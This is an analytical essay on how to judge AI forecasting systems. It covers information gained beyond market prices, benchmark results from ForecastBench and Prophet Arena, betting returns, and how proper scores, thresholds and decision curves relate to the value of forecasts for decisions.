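Adding a second set of forecasts, even random ones, slightly improves the fit to past outcomes by luck, so the measure needs a correction. With N questions, the expected gain from luck is about 1/(2N) nats, or 0.002 for 250 questions. After this correction, the average gain for ForecastBench's AI models was about 0.001 nats, based on 370,972 forecasts made between July 2024 and May 2026. The gain for the superforecasters in the July 2024 round was 0.09 nats.

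Suppose the market typically puts 60% on the outcome that occurs. A gain of 0.09 nats would raise that to nearly 66%, and a gain of 0.001 would raise it to 60.06%. Newer models did no better. Models released by mid-2024 gained 0.0014 nats on average, and models released in 2026 lost 0.0024.

The near-zero result for bare models is believable because it rests on a lot of data and agrees with what Dominus found. Vaticinus also got about the same answer when it fitted the formula on half of one round's questions and tested it on the other half.

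The superforecasters' 0.09 is much less certain. Vaticinus fitted a separate formula for each of 23 superforecasters, using only about 28 resolved market questions per person. A formula fitted to so few answers can easily look better than it is, probably by more than 1/(2N), and Vaticinus acknowledges that it couldn't run the half-and-half check on the superforecasters. When it compared both groups on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' advantage was 0.087, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177.

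The comparison also depends on the age of the market price. Vaticinus seems to have used the older price, which had a Brier score of 0.131 on those 56 questions, against 0.087 for the superforecasters' median. Dominus used the due-date price on almost the same set (57 questions) and got 0.100 against 0.083. The superforecasters' lead is therefore 0.044 over the older price but only 0.017 over the newer one. More than half of their lead over the older price probably came from news that traders also had by the due date, and most of the bare models couldn't get that news. I'd therefore ignore the headline ratio of 75 to 1, although the superforecasters probably did know something the market didn't.

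Vaticinus Research doesn't name its members but says they develop forecasting systems, so they would benefit if people came to believe that a bare model isn't enough. They released their scripts with the results, and anyone can check the algebra by hand.

### Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues measured the monetary value of forecasts with a benchmark called Prophet Arena. It takes events from the Kalshi prediction market, gives every model the same news summaries and current prices, and records each model's forecasts before the outcome. The results cover 1,367 events that ended by October 2025, 76% of them in sports.

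The return comes from betting one dollar on each contract. The bet is on yes if the model's forecast is high relative to the price of yes, and on no otherwise. A return of 1 means breaking even.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
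| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |

GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market and much better calibration, but betting on its forecasts would still have lost almost 6 cents per dollar. The 95% interval for the return is 0.90 to 0.985, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the loss. GPT-5's Brier score was better by only 0.003, which is small compared with the uncertainty of 0.006 in each score, and GPT-5 could see the market price when it made its forecasts.

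The ranking also depends on the measure. Among the market and the five models in this table, the market ranks second by Brier score, last by calibration and third by return. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks fourth by Brier score, first by calibration and second by return. According to the paper, the leading models consistently beat the market on calibration and return, but only two of the five models in this table beat it on return.

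Even the market's return of 0.899 is a low bar. A forecaster who repeats the price has no reason to prefer yes or no, and the rule buys yes in a tie, so 0.899 seems to be what somebody would get by buying yes every time. It doesn't necessarily mean that traders as a group lost 10 cents on the dollar.

A forecaster can beat the market's Brier score and still lose money. Suppose there are 100 questions, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs one cent more than the market's probability implies. On ten questions the market's probability is 50%, the AI's is 80%, and eight events happen. On the other 90 the market's probability is 10%, the AI's is 11%, and nine happen. The AI's Brier score is 0.097, better than the market's 0.106. But if the AI bets a dollar on yes whenever its probability is higher than the market's, it bets on all 100 questions. The first ten bets return $15.69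 and the other 90 return $81.82, or $97.51 on $100. Betting only on the first ten would have returned $1.57 per dollar.

An AI can also make money with a worse Brier score than the market's. If contracts cost 50 cents and 55% of them pay out, an AI that says 95% every time has a Brier score of 0.41, far worse than the market's 0.25, but gains 10% by always buying yes. Returns depend on whether the forecaster is on the right side of the price, and on the betting rule. Prophet Arena's rule forces a bet on every contract, however small the disagreement with the price, which no sensible trader would do.

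Yang and colleagues also found that several models had better Brier scores than the market when the event was far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached and news came in. The models were current in 2025, so newer ones may do better both early on and close to the event.

### Mixing the forecast with the price

An AI that is worse than the market can still improve on it, if its errors are different enough. Suppose somebody mixes the two by giving the AI's forecast a weight of w and the price a weight of 1 − w. Let D be the average squared difference between the AI's forecasts and the prices. Then

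Brier score of the mix = (1 − w) × market's score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w) × D

The last term is the benefit of disagreement between the AI and the market, so giving the AI a small weight helps whenever its Brier score is better than the market's, or worse by less than D. If the AI copies the market exactly, D is zero and mixing changes nothing.

Bridgewater's system does add to the market price. *AIA Forecaster* tested it on 322 market questions, each asked at five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but a mix of the two with a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, better than either alone.

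The formula gives nearly the same answer on separate data. On 1,750 markets still open in August 2025, the average squared difference between the system's forecasts and the prices (D) was 0.052, a typical gap of about 23 percentage points. With that value, the best weight for the AI is 35%, and the mix should score 0.104.

On the 76 market questions from the original ForecastBench round, the system did better than the market price even without using it. The price scored 0.096, the system without the price scored 0.085, and the system with the price scored 0.075 (lower is better).

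Leakage could explain some of the gain from mixing. These were backtests, and an answer leaked through the search engine looks the same as information that traders didn't have. The version of the system behind these results probably leaked much less than the one built on OSS-120b, but the gain is only 0.005, so even a small amount of leakage would matter.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* also reports small gains. Combining a model's forecast with an existing market or crowd forecast improved the Brier score by 0.00153 when the model hadn't seen that forecast and by 0.00072 when it had. So it seems better to get the AI's forecast before showing it the price, then combine the two. The useful correction from the AI also shrank as more people took part in the market, probably because the price already reflected more of the available information.

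*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) showed its model the market price on questions about what people will say on companies' earnings calls, and asked it to revise that price in light of the evidence. A cautious mix of the original price and the model's revision consistently beat the original price. Language models are unusually well suited to predicting language, so this result may not carry over to wars or elections.

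Systems from outside teams, many of which search the web, had an average gain in fit of 0.004 nats on ForecastBench, against 0.001 for the bare models. But their average falls to about zero when one round is excluded. Some of these systems could also have found the current market price, which would add information to a ten-day-old price even if the AI knew nothing that traders didn't.

Cassi's system, which does its own searches, is the best evidence that an AI can add something to the price. It beat the due-date price by 0.022, and luck alone would rarely produce a lead that large in a single test. This result doesn't really conflict with the two analyses, because bare models add next to nothing while a few systems that do their own research may add a little.

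### Trading profits

Profits are direct evidence of beating a market price, because someone had to take the other side of each bet. The most striking claim came from a founder who told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months, which would require multiplying the money almost fivefold every month. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on overall market moves, and to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

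People who lose money don't tell bloggers about it at conferences, so the success stories bloggers hear could be due to luck. Suppose 100 teams trade with AIs that have no advantage, and luck gives their yearly results a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About five of them would beat the market by 25 points or more, and those are the teams we would hear about. To rule this out, we'd need the results of everyone who tried, or a public record that a team started before it knew how its trades would turn out.

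Selection is a weaker explanation for the $2 million, because at fair odds tens of thousands of people would have to attempt such a run before one was likely to succeed by luck.

The profits may not continue, though. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could repeat them over the next seven months, the founder said no, because Kalshi has only so much easy money and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AIs were also starting to compete for what was left. Alexander credits the AI's speed, since a person may need hours to find each mispriced contract and can bet only a few thousand dollars before the price moves. This fits the finding that models help most where few people trade. But it is little evidence about whether an AI can improve on the price of a heavily traded contract, which is the price most people would look up.

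### The Federal Reserve test

The market price is hard to beat on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, for example, because large sums are at stake. In July 2026, the *Financial Times* compared forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters for decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market, but no better.

The AI's written reasons suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it cited Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which turns futures prices into probabilities of a rate change. An AI that starts from the market's probabilities and changes them only slightly will score about the same as the market.

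Superforecasters seem to have done better. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites the newspaper's finding that they were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025, and Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as saying they also beat the market in 2023. Before the September 2025 meeting, which ended in a cut, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time.

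I wouldn't read much into that one meeting. Moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't. A forecaster who made this change every time would need 24 successes to make up for one failure, and the Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year. The test since November 2024 covers about 14 decisions. The record since 2023 is longer and more convincing, but Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose which parts of the coverage to quote.

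Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will follow the market when it overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung toward no more rate rises and the superforecasters, correctly, hardly changed their forecasts. The criticism is fair for the system the *Financial Times* tested, but it doesn't apply to every AI. Bridgewater's researchers didn't give theirs market prices, and it often disagreed with the market by 20 points or more.

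### Questions without a price

Alexander points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. He asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. It estimated 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question. None of them had a market price to copy, though they may well have used the same sources, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

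An AI's score when its instructions include market prices is a poor guide to whether its forecasts add anything to those prices. The Bridgewater researchers warn that access to prices can hide large differences in forecasting ability, and ForecastBench's paired runs show how large those differences are.

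## When does a better score lead to better decisions?

People usually want forecasts to help them make decisions, but the forecaster with the better score does not always lead them to the better decision. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well a forecast matches what the forecaster believes, and proper scoring rules reward it. Quality is how well forecasts match outcomes, and correlation, calibration, the Brier score and the log score all measure parts of it. Value is what people gain by using the forecasts.

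### The cost-loss model

In the simplest model of a decision, acting costs C and prevents a loss L that an event would otherwise cause. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when p × L is more than C, so the decision threshold for p is C/L. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings.

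Suppose each of the 100 questions that A and B forecast is whether a different machine will break down. A breakdown costs 100 and a repair in advance costs 25, so the threshold for repairing a machine is a 25% chance of breakdown.

| Policy | Repairs | Breakdowns | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Always repair | 100 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Follow A (10% and 30%) | 50 | 5 | 1,750 |
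| Follow B (30% and 90%) | 100 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Perfect foresight | 20 | 0 | 500 |

Following A saves 250 compared with never repairing, which is the best policy without a forecast. That is a sixth of what perfect foresight would save. Both of B's forecasts are above 25%, so following B means repairing everything, which costs 500 more than ignoring B.

The result changes with the price of a repair:

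| Repair cost | Threshold | Best policy without a forecast | Follow A | Follow B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 15 | 15% | 1,500 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 20% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 25 | 25% | 2,000 | 1,750 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

A is useful only to someone whose threshold is between 10% and 30%. Below 10%, the user would repair after either of A's forecasts, and above 30% they would repair after neither, which is what they would have done without A. A is perfectly calibrated on these questions and has a significant correlation with the outcomes, but it doesn't help a user with a threshold of 50%. A is most useful at 20%, the base rate, where a user without a forecast has no reason to prefer repairing everything or nothing. B has the same correlation as A but isn't useful at any threshold.

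In this model, acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share e, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. The threshold is then 1%/10%, or 10%. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%. If acting prevents so little that the threshold exceeds 100%, even a perfect forecast has no value. Similarly, *Predictability past predictability present* notes that the value of a weather forecast depends partly on whether people can do anything to limit the damage.

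### Better quality, lower value

According to Murphy, the relationship between quality and value is not linear, and value may even fall as quality improves if quality is reduced to a single measure. The machine example illustrates the nonlinearity. Suppose a version of A gives less extreme probabilities, 16% and 24% instead of 10% and 30%. Its Brier score is 0.1536, which keeps about two thirds of A's lead over the base rate. But neither probability is above 25%, so a user who repairs only above that threshold never repairs anything and loses the whole saving of 250.

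Value can also fall when the Brier score improves. Suppose a language model answers the same question twice, with 6% and 16%, and the true chance is 8%. The average, 11%, has a better expected Brier score than a random pick between the two answers. But a user who should act only when the chance is above 10% would wrongly act every time if they used the average, and only half the time if they used a random pick.

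*Probability Contracts* (2026) found this in real forecasts from language models. In 3 of 20 combinations of model and cost, users would have lost more by using the average of two answers than by picking one of them at random. For one model at a threshold of 10%, averaging raised the loss by 0.0024 compared with asking once. That is about an eighth of the most anyone could have saved at that threshold, which was 0.0187.

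### A proper score is an average over thresholds

A proper score adds up what the forecasts would cost users with different thresholds. If L is 1, C equals the threshold t. A user's regret is the extra cost compared with perfect foresight. Someone who acts when nothing happens has a regret of t. Someone who fails to act when the event happens loses 1 but would have paid t with perfect foresight, so the regret is 1 − t.

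Suppose the forecast is p and the event doesn't happen. Users with thresholds below p act and waste t each, and the others waste nothing. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average regret is

∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2

The Brier score for a forecast of p when y = 0 is p², exactly twice that. If the event happens, users with thresholds above p fail to act, and their average regret is (1 − p)²/2, again half the Brier score. (Flores and colleagues leave the factor of 2 out of the theorem in their main text, but it appears in their proof.)

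In the machine example, A's Brier score is 0.150 and the base rate's is 0.160. A saves 0.05 per machine at a threshold of 20%, and the saving falls linearly to zero at 10% and 30%. Plotted against the threshold, the saving forms a triangle with an area of 0.005. The difference in Brier scores is twice that area, 0.01, so A's whole lead comes from users with thresholds between 10% and 30%.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that one method of comparison includes every proper score and every simple decision between two options as special cases. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write each score as

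score = ∫₀¹ (regret at threshold t) × (weight of t) dt

For the Brier score the weight is 2 at every threshold. For the log score it is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 51 at a threshold of 2%. When the event doesn't happen, the formula gives ∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − p), which is the log score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) also checked the log-score version numerically, and the two calculations agreed to four decimal places.

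*Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a score is proper if and only if it is the loss in some decision problem, whatever the number of options. So choosing a proper score means choosing which decisions matter. Accuracy puts all the weight on users with a threshold of 50%, for whom a false alarm is as bad as a missed event. Flores and colleagues had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes/no classification reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% reported the Brier score or the log score.

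The choice of score may also affect what an AI learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120b separately with each of five proper scores as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUC, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error.

### Rare disasters and a 2% threshold

Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Omar, estimate the chance that each of 1,000 small banks will fail this year, and ten banks fail. An early inspection costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100, so a bank is worth inspecting if its chance of failing is above 2%. Ines gives 100 banks a 9% chance of failing, and nine of them do. She gives the other 900 about a 0.1% chance, and one fails. Omar gives five banks an 80% chance, and four fail. He gives the other 995 a 0.6% chance, and six fail. Both forecasters are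 calibrated.

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0092 | 0.0068 |
| Log score | 0.0381 | 0.0391 |
| Total cost if an inspection costs 2 (threshold 2%) | 300 | 610 |
| Total cost if an inspection costs 50 (threshold 50%) | 1,000 | 850 |

Omar has a much better Brier score, but a supervisor with a threshold of 2% would lose twice as much by following him. Ines gives the supervisor 100 banks to inspect, including nine of the ten that failed, while Omar gives the supervisor five banks, including only four that failed.

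The better forecaster changes from Ines to Omar at a threshold of about 5.3%. Omar is better for users with thresholds from there to 80%, about three quarters of the range, so he wins when all thresholds count equally, as in the Brier score. The log score puts Ines slightly ahead because it gives more weight to low thresholds. If forecasts must be between 0.1% and 99.9%, as on Metaculus, thresholds below 5% get about 29% of the total weight in the log score and about 5% in the Brier score.

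For disasters, then, low thresholds often matter most, because the loss is so much larger than the cost of a precaution. Suppose a flood would cost $1 billion, a precaution costs $20 million, and the true chance is 3%. A forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who says 3%. But a government that believes the 1% forecast does nothing, which costs it $10 million more on average than taking the precaution.

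It is also hard to tell who is better at such thresholds. The supervisor's advantage from following Ines depends on five bank failures among 1,000 questions, and most disasters are much rarer.

Flores and colleagues give a medical example with real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but experts disagree on whether the risk threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared an ordinary machine-learning model with one they trained to focus on the 2% threshold.

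| | Ordinary model | Model focused on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log score | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log score, thresholds 1.66–3% only | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The focused model is much worse on the usual scores and about 20% better where the doctors have to decide.

### Murphy diagrams and decision curves

A Murphy diagram can show this kind of reversal, which a single score can't. It plots average regret against the threshold, with one curve for each forecaster. Lower is better, and the area under a curve is half the Brier score. Ehm and colleagues named the diagram after Murphy, who studied similar graphs in 1977.

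If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, as A's is never above B's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and on every proper score. If the curves cross, as Ines's and Omar's do, users should look at the part of the graph near their own threshold.

Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten invented forecasters with 21 events each, designed to resemble a real public forecasting survey. One forecaster was best over a wide range of thresholds, but four others were each the sole best at some thresholds. One of those four was best only for users with thresholds between 2% and 4%. In practice, 21 events are far too few to trust a result for such a narrow range.

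They also compared professional economists' probabilities of a US recession in the current quarter with those from a simple model based on interest rates, over 186 quarters. The economists had lower regret at every threshold, so the curves don't cross. Their lead was statistically clear only at low thresholds, and part of it came from news during the quarter that the model didn't have.

Doctors more often use decision curves, which show net benefit instead of regret:

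net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t/(1 − t)

A true positive is an event the user acted on, a false positive is an action taken when no event occurred, and N is the number of cases. A higher net benefit is better. At a threshold of 25%, A's net benefit is 0.15 − 0.35 × 1/3 = 0.033, so following A is as good as catching 3.3 breakdowns per 100 machines with no unnecessary repairs. B's net benefit is −0.067.

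The graph also has one line for acting in every case and another, at zero, for never acting. A forecast is useful only where its curve is above both. In an invented example from Vickers and colleagues, doctors use a model to decide which men need a prostate biopsy. Using the model is the best policy except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, where it is better to biopsy everyone. The graph stops at a threshold of 20% because no reasonable patient would insist on a higher risk than that before having a biopsy.

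The threshold for doing a biopsy depends on how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one dangerous cancer. If the answer is ten, the threshold is 10%, and the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Some researchers mistakenly tell patients to use a threshold between 30% and 40% because a model does best in that range, but the threshold should depend only on the harms of missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies.

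Vickers and colleagues also argue that statistical significance matters little when choosing between options. If one bus route has taken 30 minutes on average and another 35, someone in a hurry should take the faster one, even if the difference isn't significant. This argument is right when both options cost the same to use, but it is less persuasive when switching is expensive, or when the leading forecaster was picked from hundreds of entries and its lead is probably partly luck.

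### When nobody knows the threshold

The usual objection is that the people who score forecasts rarely know the users' thresholds. Vickers and colleagues reply that a forecast is useless without one, because a patient's 40% risk can't help anyone decide if nobody can say whether it is high or low. This is true for the patient but not for the publisher of the forecast. Ehm and colleagues point out that national weather centers serve a huge range of users, whose costs and losses are often unknown or confidential. The same goes for a public forecasting site.

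An average score is then a fair summary, as long as its weights are roughly right. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains that the weight of a threshold should combine how likely someone is to face it and how much is at stake there. The Brier score is exactly right for someone who will be offered a bet for which every price is equally likely. The log score fits better when the important decisions are near 0% or 100%.

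Neither score perfectly reflects how much a difference between forecasts matters for decisions. Levinstein's example is the chance that his house will burn down in the next year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot because it affects whether he should buy insurance. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million wouldn't change anything he does, but if the house burned down, the log score would penalize the lower forecast by an extra 2.3.

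Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that an average over all thresholds can mislead doctors. They imagine surgeons deciding whether to remove a cancer patient's lymph nodes. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Missing it can be fatal and removing the nodes does little harm, so the threshold for surgery is low. One test detects 95% of the cases where the cancer has spread but gives a false alarm for half of the other patients. Another detects 50% and gives a false alarm for 5%.

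| | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95% of cases | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Detects 50% of cases | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Operate on everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |

The test that misses half the cases has the better Brier score, but at a threshold of 5% it is worse than operating on everyone. This comparison slightly understates the test's value, because it assumes that surgeons treat a negative result as safe. About 12% of patients with a negative result still have cancer in their nodes, so a surgeon with a 5% threshold who knew this would operate on them too, with the same result as operating on everyone. The test that detects more cases is still better at that threshold. The less sensitive test has the better Brier score because it is better at thresholds above 20%, which make up four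 fifths of the possible range.

Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over plausible thresholds. To score forecasts for thresholds between 5% and 20%, they raise any forecast below 5% to 5%, lower any forecast above 20% to 20%, and compute the Brier score. They then subtract the score a perfect forecaster would get after the same changes. When they reproduced the comparison by Assel and colleagues, this score ranked the options almost exactly as net benefit at 5% did. The exception was operating on everyone, which is a good policy at 5% and a poor one at 20%. The score is still proper but not strictly proper. For example, forecasts of 1% and 3% get the same score because both are raised to 5%.

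Averaging across users can also hide one who does badly. In *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, Sharma (2026) considers several users with different costs and looks for weights that limit the damage in the worst case rather than on average. The method gave a better guarantee than equal or averaged weights. But in experiments on artificial data, models trained this way were not consistently better, so the guarantee may not help much in practice.

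### When the budget is fixed

Some users, like the inspector who could visit only 50 factories, can't act on every case above their threshold. For them only the ranking matters, so correlation is useful again. If the owner of the machines made exactly 50 repairs, following either A or B would cost 1,750.

Even then, two measures of ranking can disagree:

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.27 | 0.56 |
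| AUC | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Failures found with 5 inspections | about 0.5 | 4 |
| Failures found with 100 inspections | 9 | about 4.6 |

Omar's forecasts are better for a supervisor who can make five inspections, as the correlation suggests, and Ines's are better for one who can make 100, as the AUC suggests. If the budget is known, the simplest comparison is to count the events among that many of each forecaster's top-ranked cases. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC only when the budget varies. They warn against using it when users can act on as many cases as they like, because it then weights each threshold by how often the model's own forecasts fall there, so two models would in effect be scored for different sets of users.

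The level of the forecasts matters again when the budget is a maximum rather than a fixed number of repairs. Suppose a repair costs 35 and the owner can make up to 50 repairs. Neither group of machines is worth repairing, and A's forecasts of 10% and 30% correctly lead the owner to make no repairs, for a total cost of 2,000. B's forecast of 90% leads the owner to make all 50 repairs, for a total cost of 2,250.

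Knowing which of two medical models ranks patients better isn't enough to choose between them either, unless the number of patients to treat is fixed. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models of prostate cancer risk, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUC was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor couldn't tell from these facts which to use.

### Risk-averse users

The cost-loss model assumes that users care only about the average cost. Many people would rather pay a little more on average to avoid a large loss, which is why they buy insurance. To them, a loss of 100 may feel like 250, which would lower their threshold for acting from 25% to 10%.

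Yang and colleagues argue that calibration matters more to risk-averse users, who can do better with a well-calibrated forecaster even if its Brier score is much worse. The clearest case is someone who decides both whether to bet and how much. Suppose a contract that pays $1 always costs 50 cents, and a careful bettor stakes the share of their savings that gives the fastest long-run growth at even odds, which is the difference between the probabilities of yes and no. If the forecast is 60%, they stake 20% of their savings on yes.

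Suppose half of the events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 30% chance. Pia forecasts 60% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but shows no knowledge of individual events. Quentin forecasts 30% for the events with a 30% chance, but 100% for those with a 90% chance.

| | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score | What happens to the bettor's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 0 | 0.240 | They typically grow by about 2% per bet |
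| Quentin | 0.05 | 0.155 | The bettor loses everything the first time a "certain" event doesn't happen |

Quentin's forecasts contain far more information. If he said 90% instead of 100%, the bettor's savings would typically grow by about 25% per bet. His mistake would hardly affect someone who bet one dollar each time, since they would buy yes at either 90% or 100%.

Quentin's calibration error of 0.05 doesn't look alarming, because the overconfident half of his forecasts is off by only ten percentage points. His log score is a better warning for a bettor, since it is infinite. Log scores also determine the average growth rate per bet, which is what a bettor cares about. It equals the market price's log score minus the forecaster's, which for Pia is 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020.

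## Which measures should decide whether an AI forecaster is put to use?

Researchers and forecasting companies recommend different measures, partly because they have different users in mind. Paleka and colleagues recommend at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, since each weighs mistakes differently. If a system beats its rivals on all three, they would then measure the information its forecasts add to what others already know, for example by its profits on a prediction market.

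When Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, there was no standard set of questions for comparing machine forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute relies on accuracy adjusted for question difficulty, a single score that lets it rank hundreds of systems that answered different questions.

Good Judgment cares more about the questions than the score. It wants topics from decision makers, constant updating, and a variety of time horizons. According to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and most of those are database questions or have the shortest horizons. A buyer planning three years ahead learns little from them.

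Vaticinus Research wants two numbers, the Brier score and the gain in fit beyond the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* split each round's questions in half at random and ranked the systems on each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.87 for the Brier score but only 0.09 for the gain in fit. So the gain in fit can describe a large group of models, but a buyer can't use it to choose between two systems.

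Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object to trading profit as a measure of forecasting skill because it also depends on the size and timing of the bets. They cite a 57-day test in which six AI models traded with real money. On Kalshi all six lost between 16% and 30.8%, while on Polymarket the average loss was 1.1%. Differences between the questions on the two sites may explain some of the gap, but a measure that varies so much by platform is a poor guide to forecasting skill. Trading profit is still the right measure for someone who wants to trade.

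Apart from trading profit, none of these measures includes what a wrong forecast costs the user.

### A test for one user

Suppose a manufacturer receives 400 deliveries of parts a month. A late delivery costs it $20,000, and a backup order that prevents the loss costs $2,000. A backup order is worth placing when the chance of a late delivery is above a threshold of 10% ($2,000 ÷ $20,000).

The manufacturer should compare the AI with the cheapest alternative it already has. Here that is a rule of thumb: place a backup order whenever the supplier was late in the previous quarter. For other users it may be a market price, a base rate or an experienced employee.

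The AI then forecasts the company's upcoming deliveries for three months before anyone acts on its forecasts. This avoids leaked answers, and the company doesn't have to guess whether a score on election forecasts carries over to car parts. In this invented example, 96 of the 1,200 deliveries are late.

| Policy | Backup orders | Late deliveries with no backup | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never order a backup | 0 | 96 | $1,920,000 |
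| Rule of thumb | 200 | 56 | $1,520,000 |
| AI, threshold 10% | 300 | 36 | $1,320,000 |
| Always order a backup | 1,200 | 0 | $2,400,000 |

The AI saves $200,000 compared with the rule of thumb. Even at $8 a forecast, it would cost only $9,600 for the three months.

If the AI had lost, the proper scores and calibration would help explain why. Perhaps the deliveries it gave a 15% chance of being late were late only 5% of the time, so the company paid for hundreds of useless backup orders. Recalibration might fix that, but it couldn't help if the deliveries the AI gave a 5% chance and those it gave a 30% chance were late equally often.

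Correlation is useful as a first screen for dropping hopeless systems. About 120 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25, and comparing costs takes far more. But a system that passes this screen can still forecast badly. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested five setups of two small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions. All five ranked the questions well above chance, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.75, but their Brier scores ran from 0.159 to 0.250, worse than the 0.127 for always forecasting the base rate of 15%. Giving one of the models a news search worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 but raised its AUC from 0.707 to 0.722, so someone judging the search by AUC alone would have kept it.

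### How many questions a test needs

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the number needed to detect a difference between their average scores is

n = (2.8 × SD ÷ difference)²

where SD is the standard deviation of the score differences on individual questions. The 2.8 is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, plus 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With an SD of 0.15, a gap of 0.02 in the Brier score needs 441 questions and a gap of 0.01 needs 1,764.

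The 0.15 comes from a formula in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's paper. If the true chance of an event is q, the SD of the difference between two forecasts' Brier scores is 2√(q(1 − q)) times the gap between the forecasts. For an event with a 50% chance, the SD equals the gap, so forecasts 15 percentage points apart give 0.15. Their figures are 348 and 1,392 questions because they use a one-sided test. They simulated agents that were slightly better informed than the market. After about 350 questions, three of these agents led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was significant.

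Published results allow a check on the 0.15:

| Comparison | SD of the difference | Questions for a gap of 0.02 | Questions for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | 0.15 | 441 | 1,764 |
| Two Claude models on Polymarket, from Li and colleagues | about 0.16 | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Bridgewater's system and superforecasters, from *AIA Forecaster* | about 0.07 | about 100 | about 400 |

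The last two SDs are calculated from the published interval and p-value. The Bridgewater figure is probably lower because many ForecastBench questions were nearly settled, so both sides gave similar forecasts.

Comparing forecasters on different questions takes far more data than comparing them on the same questions. Lu reports a standard error of 0.0189 for the Metaculus experts over 157 questions, which implies a standard deviation of 0.24 for individual Brier scores. If two forecasters with that standard deviation answered separate sets of questions, each would need to answer about 2,260 to detect a difference of 0.02 in their mean scores.

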